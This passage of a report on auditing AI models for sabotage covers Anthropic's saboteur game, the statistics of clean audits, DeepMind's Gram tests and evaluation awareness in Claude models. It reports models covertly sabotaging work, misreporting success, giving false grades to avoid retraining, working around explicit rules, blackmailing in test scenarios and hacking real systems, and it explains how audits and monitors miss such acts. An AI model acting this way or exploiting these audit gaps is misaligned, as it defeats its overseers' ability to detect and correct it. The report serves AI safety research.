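Those last two verdicts are correct but not very reassuring. The benign models also produced worrying transcripts. One of these models, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false and misleading report. Bowman looked for more examples of clear sabotage but could not substantiate any. In a real audit, the team would have followed up on these warning signs, and a probability just below 50% would hardly justify releasing a model.

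Five correct answers are also a small sample. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32, and someone who knew that exactly three were saboteurs would have a one in ten chance of guessing which three. Bowman had much stronger evidence than the score alone, because he found overt sabotage by each of the three.

In another transcript, an employee cites a nonexistent emergency authority and orders a model to release an AI system outside the company. The model correctly refuses, but in its private reasoning it describes its "actual hidden goal" as sabotaging Anthropic and considers that refusing might earn it more autonomy for sabotage later. The refusal alone would not distinguish a model that follows security policy from one that is waiting for a better opportunity. This model was the saboteur trained on documents about Claude turning against Anthropic, so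 it may partly have been repeating what it had read about itself, though its destructive actions elsewhere make the statement more convincing.

### How the averages hid two saboteurs

Petri produced a summary and a set of average scores for each model. Both revealed the most destructive saboteur. For the two subtle saboteurs, the summaries did not mention sabotage and the average scores were no worse than those of the benign models. Yet the judge had almost always scored and described the individual transcripts correctly. Treutlein and colleagues found that the evidence was lost when the system combined thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other odd behaviour.

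Invented numbers show how easily this happens. Suppose a benign model averages 0.200 for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 1. A saboteur behaves in the same way except in 10 of its 2,100 transcripts, which score 1. Its average is then

0.200 + 10 × (1 − 0.200) / 2,100 ≈ 0.204.

If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, chance will typically shift an average of 2,100 scores by 0.25 / √2,100, or about 0.005. The ten acts of sabotage shift it by less than that. But a reviewer who sorts the transcripts by score will find all ten at or near the top.

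Reading 2,100 transcripts at one a minute would take 35 hours, so Bowman went through those with the highest scores for concerning behaviour and found most of the incriminating examples this way. A score for "unprompted bizarre behavior" was particularly useful, perhaps because sabotage makes little sense as a response to an ordinary request.

The benign models' erratic behaviour made the averages less useful than usual. The commercial version of Sonnet 4.5 scored much better than all five models in the game. If the benign models had behaved as well as that, the averages would have exposed all three saboteurs. But an auditor who used the commercial model as the standard would have found both benign models suspicious too. A high average shows that something is wrong with a model, but not whether the cause is a bad objective or just clumsy training.

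Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes an earlier exercise with the same problem. The automated audit rated four subtly misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4 as worse than the matching baseline models. A brief human review then found highly concerning deception in all four, but it also found some concerning behaviour in all four baselines because of how Anthropic had trained them.

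Software could take over part of what Bowman did by sorting the transcripts, selecting the worst and making sure they reach the final summary. The judgment that three strange coding sessions form a pattern but one false report from a monitor does not is harder to automate. The game did not include an agent that worked from the top of a sorted list, so nobody knows how much of the gap such an agent would close.

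Reading the highest-scored transcripts first also relies on the judge, because the reviewer will never see an act of sabotage that the judge gives a low score. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had researchers spend tens of hours reading transcripts from training and from the automated audit. They chose a substantial minority of these without using the judge's scores, for example at random or by searching for particular words, and did not find many important misses.

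Bowman did miss some evidence. When given the single line "The next time I'm deployed," to continue, one saboteur wrote that it planned to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. This method resembles the text-completion tools in AuditBench.

### What 2,100 clean transcripts can rule out

Suppose an audit of this size finds no sabotage at all. If a model sabotages a fraction p of its test conversations, and the tests are independent, the probability that none of n tests contains sabotage is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 2,100 tests, that probability falls to 5% when

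p = 1 − 0.05^(1/2,100) ≈ 0.0014.

With 95% confidence, the rate is therefore at most about 0.14%, or one conversation in 700. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

The real bound is probably looser. Three transcripts from the same seed are not fully independent. If they always turned out alike, there would be only 700 separate tests, and the bound would rise to 0.43%. If the judge and the human reader together detect only half of the bad transcripts, the bound for 2,100 tests doubles to 0.29%. If the 2,100 transcripts in the game were the total for all five models, each model had only about 420, which gives a bound of 0.7%.

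A test also provides little evidence if the model overlooks the chance to misbehave. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic by placing such chances later in the conversation, among mundane material. Several models then took fewer surprising actions on their own initiative. In the transcripts, some appeared to have missed or ignored the opportunity.

Even a bound of exactly 0.14% would apply only to situations like those in the tests. The saboteurs behaved much like the benign models on most work unrelated to Anthropic. An auditor who tested one of them only on such work could have collected 2,100 clean transcripts even if that model regularly sabotaged its developer.

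Audit scenarios can also differ noticeably from real work. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real coding work, and asked which was the test. The audit scenarios tempted a model to cheat on an impossible programming task. The judge mistook the audit transcript for the real one in only 4.6% of comparisons, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. When the researchers gave Petri real system prompts, tool descriptions and code, the figure rose to 32.8%. Sonnet 4.5's rate of cheating did not change significantly in the more realistic versions. This is mildly reassuring, but it covers only one model and one kind of misconduct.

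A rate of 0.14% is also high for a model in wide use. In a million working sessions, it would mean about 1,400 acts of sabotage. Some serious incidents are much rarer. In 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or one in 47,000 transcripts. At that rate, a sample of 2,100 transcripts would have only about a 4% chance of containing an incident, and an auditor would need about 140,000 to have a 95% chance. The true rate may be a little different, because the search relied on an AI agent and missed some relevant transcripts. Anthropic later found a fourth incident among them.

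A model might keep its sabotage this rare on purpose, but when Anthropic asked several Claude models to take a harmless action at a set low rate, they stopped taking it altogether under realistic conditions.

### How far a clean audit should lower suspicion

The bound says nothing about how likely the model was to be a saboteur in the first place. For that, an auditor needs Bayes' rule and two rates. Let d be the probability that the audit flags a saboteur and f the probability that it flags a harmless model. After a clean audit,

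odds of a saboteur = earlier odds × (1 − d) / (1 − f).

An auditor who starts with a 10% suspicion that a model is a saboteur has odds of 1 to 9. If the audit catches 95% of saboteurs and wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, a clean result multiplies those odds by 0.05 / 0.90, and the probability falls to 0.6%. The table gives the final probability for other detection rates and for a starting suspicion of 1%. All the rates are illustrative, and the false-alarm rate is always 10%.

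| Share of saboteurs the audit catches | Suspicion after a clean audit, starting from 1% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 5.8% |
| 37% | 0.7% | 7.2% |
| 10% | 1% | 10% |

In the last row, the audit flags saboteurs no more often than harmless models, so a clean result carries no information.

The table includes a row for 37% because the game's score is consistent with a detection rate that low. An audit that catches 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The false-alarm rate is even less certain. An audit that wrongly flags 78% of harmless models would still clear both benign ones about 5% of the time. This uncertainty matters less for interpreting a clean audit. With a detection rate of 95% and a starting suspicion of 10%, raising the false-alarm rate from 10% to 50% raises the suspicion remaining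 after a clean audit only from 0.6% to 1.1%. The higher rate would still matter a great deal to a company, which would have to investigate half of its harmless models before releasing them.

The detection rate also depends on the kind of saboteur, and is probably well above 37% for a model that deletes files and writes about its hidden goal. Treutlein and colleagues call their saboteurs "overt" because they did not train the models to hide from an audit. They also acknowledge that prefilling and access to the private reasoning may have exposed these models only because of how the team had trained them.

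A more careful saboteur might do its work slightly worse than it could, with errors that look like honest mistakes. No single transcript would be incriminating, so an auditor would find nothing at the top of the sorted list. The auditor would have to compare the model's average performance on different kinds of task, and Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their automated agents do this effectively. Anthropic reported that an earlier audit agent missed three of ten planted behaviours in its tests, including one of this type. A model that recognises audits and misbehaves only outside them would be hard to catch for the same reason.

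Suppose half of possible saboteurs are overt and the audit catches 95% of them, while the other half are careful and it catches 20%. The overall detection rate is then 57.5%, and a clean audit lowers a 10% probability that the model is a saboteur to about 5%. Careful saboteurs account for about 94% of that remaining probability. Running the same audit again would do little to reduce it, because the second audit would tend to miss the same models.

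Anthropic listed the saboteur experiment among its reasons for believing that Opus 4.6 could not hide dangerous goals from an audit. The company acknowledged in its report that it had not repeated all of its exercises with its newest tools or with test models based on its most capable systems, which would be the most likely to evade detection. The experiment supports the narrower claim that the audit would probably detect a model that was openly working against the company in situations Petri can simulate.

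### An auditor who works for the developer

Bowman's experience probably helped, since someone who has read many Claude transcripts knows what ordinary clumsiness looks like. An outsider given the same two hours might have cleared a sabotaging model or accused a benign one. Because only one auditor took part, it's unclear how much the result depended on the method and how much on the auditor's skill.

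Bowman also works for the company whose models and methods were being tested. The game limited the effect of any bias, since an answer key would have exposed a lenient judgement. A real audit has no answer key, so if the company wants to release the model and an employee wrongly decides that a suspicious transcript is just erratic behaviour, nothing in the procedure will reveal the mistake.

Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It has now made the tool more independent by handing its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds software for testing AI. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version as a collaboration with a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Outsiders can therefore run similar tests, although they still have to choose the seeds and read the transcripts themselves.

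In the institute's own sabotage tests, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed three Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The researchers could read the full reasoning of the Claude models but not of GPT-5. In Anthropic's game, an auditor who could not read the reasoning would have recorded the transcript about the false emergency order as a correct refusal.

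## How Google DeepMind tells sabotage from overeagerness

Anthropic trained the saboteurs in its game to do harm, but a commercial model that disables a safeguard during an audit may have been pursuing a goal of its own, or may only have been removing an obstacle to its task. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, built an audit called Gram (Gauging Realistic Agentic Misbehavior) partly to distinguish between these explanations. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of simulated runs and attributes many of these cases to "overeagerness".

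The Gram team uses "overeagerness" more broadly than usual. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) defines it as going beyond what a reasonable user would expect while still pursuing the user's goal. A saboteur pursues a different goal. The Gram team also counts excessive role-play as overeagerness, although a model playing a villain isn't obviously trying to help anyone.

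### Seventeen simulated jobs

Gram builds on Petri, the automated tester that Anthropic used in its game. In all 17 scenarios, Gemini works as a coding or research agent. The post *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes two kinds of scenario. In scenarios about instrumental goals, a misaligned AI would have a reason to protect itself or gain power. For example, an agent that maintains the software monitoring other AI models could quietly weaken it. In scenarios about implicit constraints, sabotage would help the agent finish a legitimate job in a way the user never ruled out but wouldn't want. For example, an agent told to speed up a program could do so by deleting the safety checks.

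Petri's auditor normally tries to bring out bad behaviour, sometimes by prefilling the agent's reply with misaligned reasoning. The Gram team wanted to know what Gemini would do without this intervention, so they told their auditor to simulate the setting and watch. When they told it to red-team instead, the rate of misbehaviour rose to as much as 8%.

None of these figures estimates how often Gemini sabotages real work, since every scenario contains a temptation. If every scenario had the same number of runs, the average of 2% to 3% could mean either that Gemini occasionally misbehaves in all 17 scenarios or that it misbehaves in 34% to 51% of the runs of one scenario and never in the others. A general aim to sabotage would fit the first pattern better.

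A high score from a judge model doesn't establish the motive either. For *SysAdmin* (2026), a test of power-seeking, researchers reviewed behaviour their AI judge had flagged in Gemini models and concluded that some of it was error or hallucination. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, would finish its assigned task and then start on the next one in a queue mentioned in its instructions, guessing what to do from the task's name.

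### Changing one feature and running it again

The Gram team use an investigator agent to find out why a model misbehaved. Petri's auditor improvises, so two runs of the same scenario produce different conversations. If the investigator edited the scenario between runs, a change in the model's behaviour could come from either the edit or the improvisation. The investigator therefore first builds a fixed copy of the scenario, with the same system prompt, tools and sequence of events. It runs Gemini in the copy and adjusts the copy until the misbehaviour recurs reliably. Then it lists possible causes, edits the copy to remove one of them, and compares how often Gemini misbehaves with and without the edit.

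The team tried this on a scenario in which Gemini summarises a budget spreadsheet recommending the model's replacement. When the investigator removed the threat of replacement, which was a sentence about wiping the model's weights, sabotage fell from 6.2% of runs to 0.2%. In 500 runs of each version, that would be 31 acts of sabotage against 1, a gap too large to plausibly be chance. A small experiment could have missed the difference, because at a true rate of 6.2%, 20 runs would contain no sabotage about 28% of the time (0.938²⁰ ≈ 0.28).

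What the deletion shows about motive is less clear. The threat gives a model that values its survival a reason to act, but it also makes the scene resemble a familiar story about a rogue AI, and deleting the sentence removes both. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, which describes several investigations of this kind, calls careful edits by far the most effective way to verify an explanation, but also notes the difficulty of knowing what an edit has changed.

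The investigator next removed phrases describing the agent as "a powerful agentic AI" in a "sandboxed environment", and sabotage fell further. The framing apparently mattered, which is weak evidence against a survival motive, since a model trying to survive would have much the same reason to act however the prompt described it. A sharper test would keep the threat and remove only these phrases. If sabotage nearly disappeared, the threat alone could not explain it.

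*How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports a much larger experiment of this type. Researchers switched 12 features on and off at random in 11 environments, with 23 models and more than 600,000 runs. Six features, such as whether humans were monitoring the model, were strategic, meaning they should matter to a model with aims of its own. The other six included the date and explicit instructions not to misbehave. Each group explained roughly half of the changes in behaviour. A conflict between the AI's goals and its operators' goals, for example, made unsanctioned actions about 1.5 times as common. UK AISI acknowledges that the even split partly reflects which features the researchers chose, but it is a reason not to assume that overeagerness explains most misbehaviour in every model.

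Reading a transcript is not a good substitute for these experiments, even with tools for inspecting the model's internals. Anthropic gave AI predictors a transcript and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Predictors that could also use an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder did no better than one with only the transcript.

### Role-play and goal-seeking

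The Gram team found that when Gemini detects a fictional scenario, it tends to play along, which in a misalignment test can mean playing a misaligned AI. Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* describes the same tendency in three public tests. In one, an AI that is about to be wiped learns that the executive responsible is having an affair. Gemini called this a "classic puzzle setup" with blackmail as the solution. Across the tests, Gemini acted unethically more often than average when it thought the scenario was a puzzle or simulation, and less often when it suspected a trap or a safety test. This is a correlation, and Google DeepMind has no direct evidence that these beliefs caused the behaviour.

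Excessive goal-seeking means pursuing a task past limits the user would expect the model to respect. In another of the three tests, Gemini had 15 tries to guess a number between 1 and 1,024, with hints that were wrong 30% of the time. The prompt told it not to cheat, and one version said giving up was fine. Gemini still frequently looked up the answer or found another way around the puzzle. Because the prompt explicitly ruled out cheating, a missing instruction can't be the whole explanation.

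The best support for the team's account comes from Gram. Lindner and colleagues found that sabotage tended to fall close to zero when they made the environments more realistic and removed nudges to misbehave. A model that wanted to do damage would have more to gain when the work looked real, so the result weakens the case for a settled aim to do damage. It doesn't rule one out, because such a model might also be more careful in realistic settings.

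Simulated work can look artificial even when the auditor is neutral. Lim and Neo gave Gram's "observe" prompt to an auditor that built coding scenarios from scratch, then showed a judge each transcript beside a genuine one and asked which was real. The judge chose the audit 29% of the time. When the auditor continued a real session from the middle, the figure was 42%, almost the same as the 43% for comparisons between two genuine sessions. Lim and Neo used a low-cost auditor model, so Gram's own transcripts may be more convincing.

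### What a settled aim would look like

If Gemini consistently aimed to sabotage, its misbehaviour should favour the same outcome across different tasks, persist when the scenario has no dramatic story, and become more common when it has a better opportunity. The team looked for this pattern with honeypots, which are tasks that give a misaligned model an opportunity an honest model would have no reason to take. They took the tasks from Google's real alignment research code and added no vulnerabilities. In one task, Gemini reviews changes that include an upgrade to a monitor for scheming, which is the covert pursuit of goals a model's developers would oppose. A scheming model could find an excuse to undo the upgrade.

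None of the three Gemini models schemed without special prompting. The team then tried ten prompts that encouraged the models to act independently or think about their situation, without giving them a hidden goal. Two of the prompts led to scheming, but only in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

To check that the honeypots could catch a scheming model, the team gave Gemini 3.1 Pro hidden goals, such as winning legal personhood for language models. With these goals, the model sabotaged work more often on every honeypot. It did so most often on code that monitors models like itself, where sabotage would be most useful to it. The team would expect this pattern from a model with a settled goal, although a model told to adopt a goal may only be role-playing.

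Concealment is another sign of sabotage. The post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a coding task in which the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking had to fix a long list of errors before saving its work. In 13% of runs, it found a way around this requirement. The rate fell smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors, which suggested that the model was avoiding effort. They then let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It did not choose a narrower review more often after avoiding the fixes, so they found no substantial evidence of misalignment. However, the model might have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice.

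An explicit ban can show whether a model misunderstood a limit or disregarded it. Lim and Neo gave three coding models a job that required editing a locked file. Without a rule against it, the models tried to get around the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 runs. The researchers then added a project rule against editing such files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped trying, so they had probably mistaken the lock for a fault. Kimi K3 still tried in 13 runs. In one, it acknowledged the rule as "a hard constraint" and then reasoned, "I need to work around it."

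Kimi K3's action counts as overeagerness because the model was still trying to finish the user's job, but it was not an innocent mistake. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* classes a harmful action as a mistake if the model didn't realise it was causing harm, and as misalignment if it knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead. An auditor therefore has to establish both whose goal the model was pursuing and what it knew.

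### Anthropic's summer 2026 study

The Gram team tried not to push Gemini towards misbehaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, published by Anthropic, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the worst behaviour they could find. They used Petri to test models from six companies and refined their scenarios until a model did something alarming.

| Behaviour | Example | How often |
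|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | An agent secretly disables a training change it objects to | Gemini 3.1 Pro in 11 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 in 1, ten other models in none |
| Assisting fraud | An agent alters company records to hide a founder's payment to himself | DeepSeek V4 in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in 1 |
| Motivated mislabelling | A judge model gives a false grade because it dislikes how the true one will be used | Claude Mythos Preview in 85.6% of calls, GPT-5.5 in 11.1% |
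| Coaching a whistleblower | Claude Opus 4.5 helps a hesitant employee raise a misreported safety result outside the company | No rate for coaching; models leaked information themselves in 0 to 3 of 20 runs |

These rates are not comparable with Gram's 2% to 3%, and they don't rank the models fairly, because the researchers tailored each scenario to some models more than others.

To judge motive, Lynch and colleagues looked at what the model seemed to believe, what else it could have done, its written reasoning, and how it behaved in similar runs. In the sabotage case, Gemini reasoned that if it openly cancelled the training run, its colleagues would only restart it, so it had to "intervene subtly". It made the change ineffective, reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked directly. This looks much more like sabotage than excessive helpfulness. But the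 scenario included old messages in which the agent had already objected to the experiment, so Gemini may have been continuing the character they established. It said it suspected a test in 12 of the 20 runs, and sabotaged covertly in 7 of those 12 and 4 of the other 8. That difference is too small to show whether the suspicion affected what it did.

The mislabelling experiment isolates the motive better. Claude models had to label 18 transcripts as "compliant" or "non-compliant". In each transcript another model had refused an instruction, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would be used to train the behaviour out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. The rate was 16.7% when it was told this about transcripts labelled "compliant", and 27.8% when no consequence was stated. Opus 4.8's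 rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3% when the consequence was moved from the "non-compliant" label to the "compliant" one.

Gram's investigator deleted a threat, but reversing a consequence is a better test. In the reversal test, both versions of the prompt were equally dramatic and mentioned training, and they differed only in which label would be penalised. Confusion about the word "compliant" would have affected both versions, so it can't explain why the results differed. Some Claude models still gave the false label when they had an explicit option to decline.

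This is also a problem for audits that rely on AI judges. In a further test, Petri's auditor had to label the model it had just examined. As the auditor, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the wrong label in all ten runs when the correct label would have led to training against a refusal. When the consequence was reversed, the three auditor models tested made no errors in 30 runs.

### When the damage is the same

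*If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that when an agent deletes its company's monitoring code, the motive matters even though the code is lost either way, because the motive determines the remedy. If the model was confused, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough, but a model that meant to escape oversight would look for a way around the filter. The locked-file case shows this difference on a small scale, since one written rule was enough for the other two models but not for Kimi K3. A settled aim would also make separate incidents more dangerous because they could all serve the same goal.

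An overeager model can do serious harm and may be hard to stop, which is the argument against relying on the distinction between sabotage and overeagerness. In replies to readers, the Gram team say that a model too sensitive to trigger phrases is effectively misaligned, because people will never avoid every such phrase. They are also unsure how much a willingness to play a misaligned AI differs from being "a hair-trigger away from being misaligned".

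In the cybersecurity tests where Claude models broke into real systems, Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It first concluded that the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation, as Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning. Researchers later reran parts of that model's transcript with edited evidence. The model's actions did not meaningfully change when the evidence that the systems were real was made clearer, and it stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards carrying on.

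Greater realism reduced sabotage in Gram but barely affected Mythos 5, so a model's statement that it is in a simulation doesn't show that it is role-playing unless developers also test whether realism changes its behavior. Such a statement can also mislead the people or software monitoring the model. Anthropic found that its new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's claim that nothing was real as true. Developers therefore need to restrict what an agent can do before they know its motive, and investigate the motive to learn whether those restrictions will keep working.

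## Auditing Claude Mythos 5.2, a model that suspects it is being tested

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its misalignment as low. The model rarely misbehaved in the test most like Mythos 5's break-ins. But it suspected more often than other recent Claude models did that it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour harder to interpret.

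### Who tested the model

Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Evidence about the goals of one should therefore mostly apply to the other. Fable is open to everyone and has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

Anthropic did most of the alignment testing itself. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the system card part by part. The card's alignment chapter covers reward hacking during training, impossible tasks, honesty, an automated audit and the model's behaviour in pilot use. Anthropic also had white-box access and tested how well the model could control what it wrote in its reasoning.

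The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Such access is not guaranteed, since AISI did not get the previous model, Mythos 5.1, before its release (eWeek, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

METR, a research nonprofit, examined how well Mythos 5.2 could automate AI research (METR, 2026). It used the model through Anthropic's API, sent the company a questionnaire and interviewed a researcher. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR's observations date from September 23, almost seven weeks before the release, and do not cover the model's goals.

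### A weakened sandbox and a low rating

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. For one test, Anthropic weakened the sandbox and counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

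The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% means very little. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference that small, Anthropic would need about 120,000 scenarios for each model. The fall from 39% is much too large to be noise in any reasonably sized test, but it could reflect improved training or the models' knowledge that they were being evaluated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed over the same two explanations for a similar improvement in newer models after an incident involving Mythos 5.

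AISI asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, which measured their ability to do so rather than their inclination. Recent models escaped unnoticed more often than earlier ones.

Anthropic's risk rating depends on more than the audit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and since reviewed by METR, sets out eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and others concern safeguards that would limit the damage from a misaligned model. The alignment assessment is one of four arguments for the claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. One limitation Anthropic lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

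Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that "low" is still right for Mythos 5.2. A company could reasonably give that rating to a model with a doubtful objective if it thought the model could do little to pursue it, so the rating doesn't show whether the model's goals are good.

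### How suspicion weakens a clean result

The pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Anthropic's measure gave 43%, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A transcript counts only if it scores at least 6, meaning that readings from inside the model connect its awareness of a test to something it chose to do.

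A case where the model briefly wonders whether it is being tested and then carries on as usual would count towards AISI's figure but not Anthropic's. The tests also differed, so the two percentages don't contradict each other.

The way auditors measure suspicion greatly affects what a clean audit can rule out. The 0.14% limit on sabotage from 2,100 clean transcripts assumes that any of them could have exposed the model. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it has not thought of a test. If it thinks of one in 96% of transcripts, only 84 could have exposed it, and the upper limit on its rate of sabotage when unsuspecting rises to 3.5%. If auditors exclude only the transcripts in which suspicion changes its behaviour, and these make up 43%, then 1,197 remain and the limit is 0.25%. The 3.5% limit is pessimistic because a model can consider that it is being tested without acting on the thought.

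Neither percentage shows whether suspicion makes the model behave better or worse. Gemini, for example, acted unethically more often than average when it thought a scenario was a puzzle. cheema mainly criticises Anthropic for reporting how often Mythos 5.2 is aware of a test while giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on its behaviour.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reviews conflicting research on whether other models behave differently when they suspect a test. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that models that voice suspicion often behave more safely. This is a correlation, and an obviously harmful request could prompt both the suspicion and the refusal. Schoen and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence, because they added or removed reasoning about being tested and found that the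 rate of covert actions changed. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) made similar changes to the reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on their answers. The effect probably varies between models, so Anthropic would need to measure it in Mythos 5.2.

OpenAI faces the same difficulty with GPT-6.2 Astra, also released in November 2026. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. As with Mythos 5.2, the improvement came with more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated, according to its system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in a separate review.

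In two of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Test awareness is a weaker reason to discount this result, because a model trying to look honest would have mentioned the obstacles. OpenAI found that instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that audits can miss narrow hidden loyalties. Research has also found that a model can mislead an audit if it knows the methods used.

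### Realistic scenarios and real use

To reduce the model's suspicion, auditors can make tests look somewhat more like ordinary work, as Kissane and colleagues showed by giving Petri real system prompts and code. However, they measured realism with a judge that compared finished transcripts, and the model under audit might still recognize a test that the judge would mistake for ordinary work.

An incident at AISI suggests that realism in testing has a limit. In July 2026, the institute gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as was standard practice there at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted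 malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The maintainer was a real person, so no scenario could have been more realistic in that respect. Yet *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model had reasoned that its targets were simulated. It often did the same, with invalid justifications, when the researchers recreated the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

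Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model that behaves badly and says that nothing is real could make the same mistake during real work, as Mythos 5 did. Good behaviour in a suspected test may be a result of the test.

With data from real use, auditors don't have to imitate work. Mythos 5.2's assessment included its behaviour in pilot use, and Anthropic runs automated monitors over records of internal use. But auditors can't choose the situations, and a month of routine coding may contain no opportunity to weaken a safeguard. By the time a monitor finds an incident, the damage may already have happened. Monitors can also miss an incident, as Anthropic's would have done with Mythos 5.

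Models sometimes suspect a test even in real conversations. Donnelly and colleagues gave the open model Qwen3.5-27B prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. In 9.5% of its responses, the model wrote that someone might be evaluating it, and in 7.5% it wrote that the prompt looked like a test question. Some of the users may have been testing the chatbot. An auditor could use such a rate as a baseline, because suspicion is less useful for distinguishing tests from real use if it is equally common in both.

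### Suspicion the model never voices

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by having another model search the written reasoning for remarks about tests. This can be misleading, because such remarks can become less common even as models identify more tests when asked. When AISI asked Claude Opus 4.6 after an interaction whether it had been a test, the model identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But the rate of unprompted remarks about being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Asking afterwards may also prompt a suspicion that the model didn't have while it was working.

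To test methods for detecting unvoiced awareness, Donnelly and colleagues needed a model whose awareness they could check. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of AI models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. The model began adding the symbol to its own answers, but it also discussed tests at length in its reasoning. The researchers then trained it on edited answers that left out this discussion and kept the symbol.

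The model's use of the symbol depended strongly on what it was told about its situation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model added the symbol to 5% of answers. This rose to 94% when the system prompt said the model was under evaluation, and fell to zero when the prompt said it was not.

The researchers then used the model's activations to predict whether the symbol would appear. They tried probes, activation oracles and the Jacobian lens, a method similar to the logit lens that uses an average estimate of what the remaining layers do. They built these tools, which therefore had no information about the symbol's new meaning, on the original Qwen. The table shows the best version of each method at its strongest position, just before the model started to reason. Guessing would score 0.5.

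| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench (evaluation awareness) | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers (evaluation awareness) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

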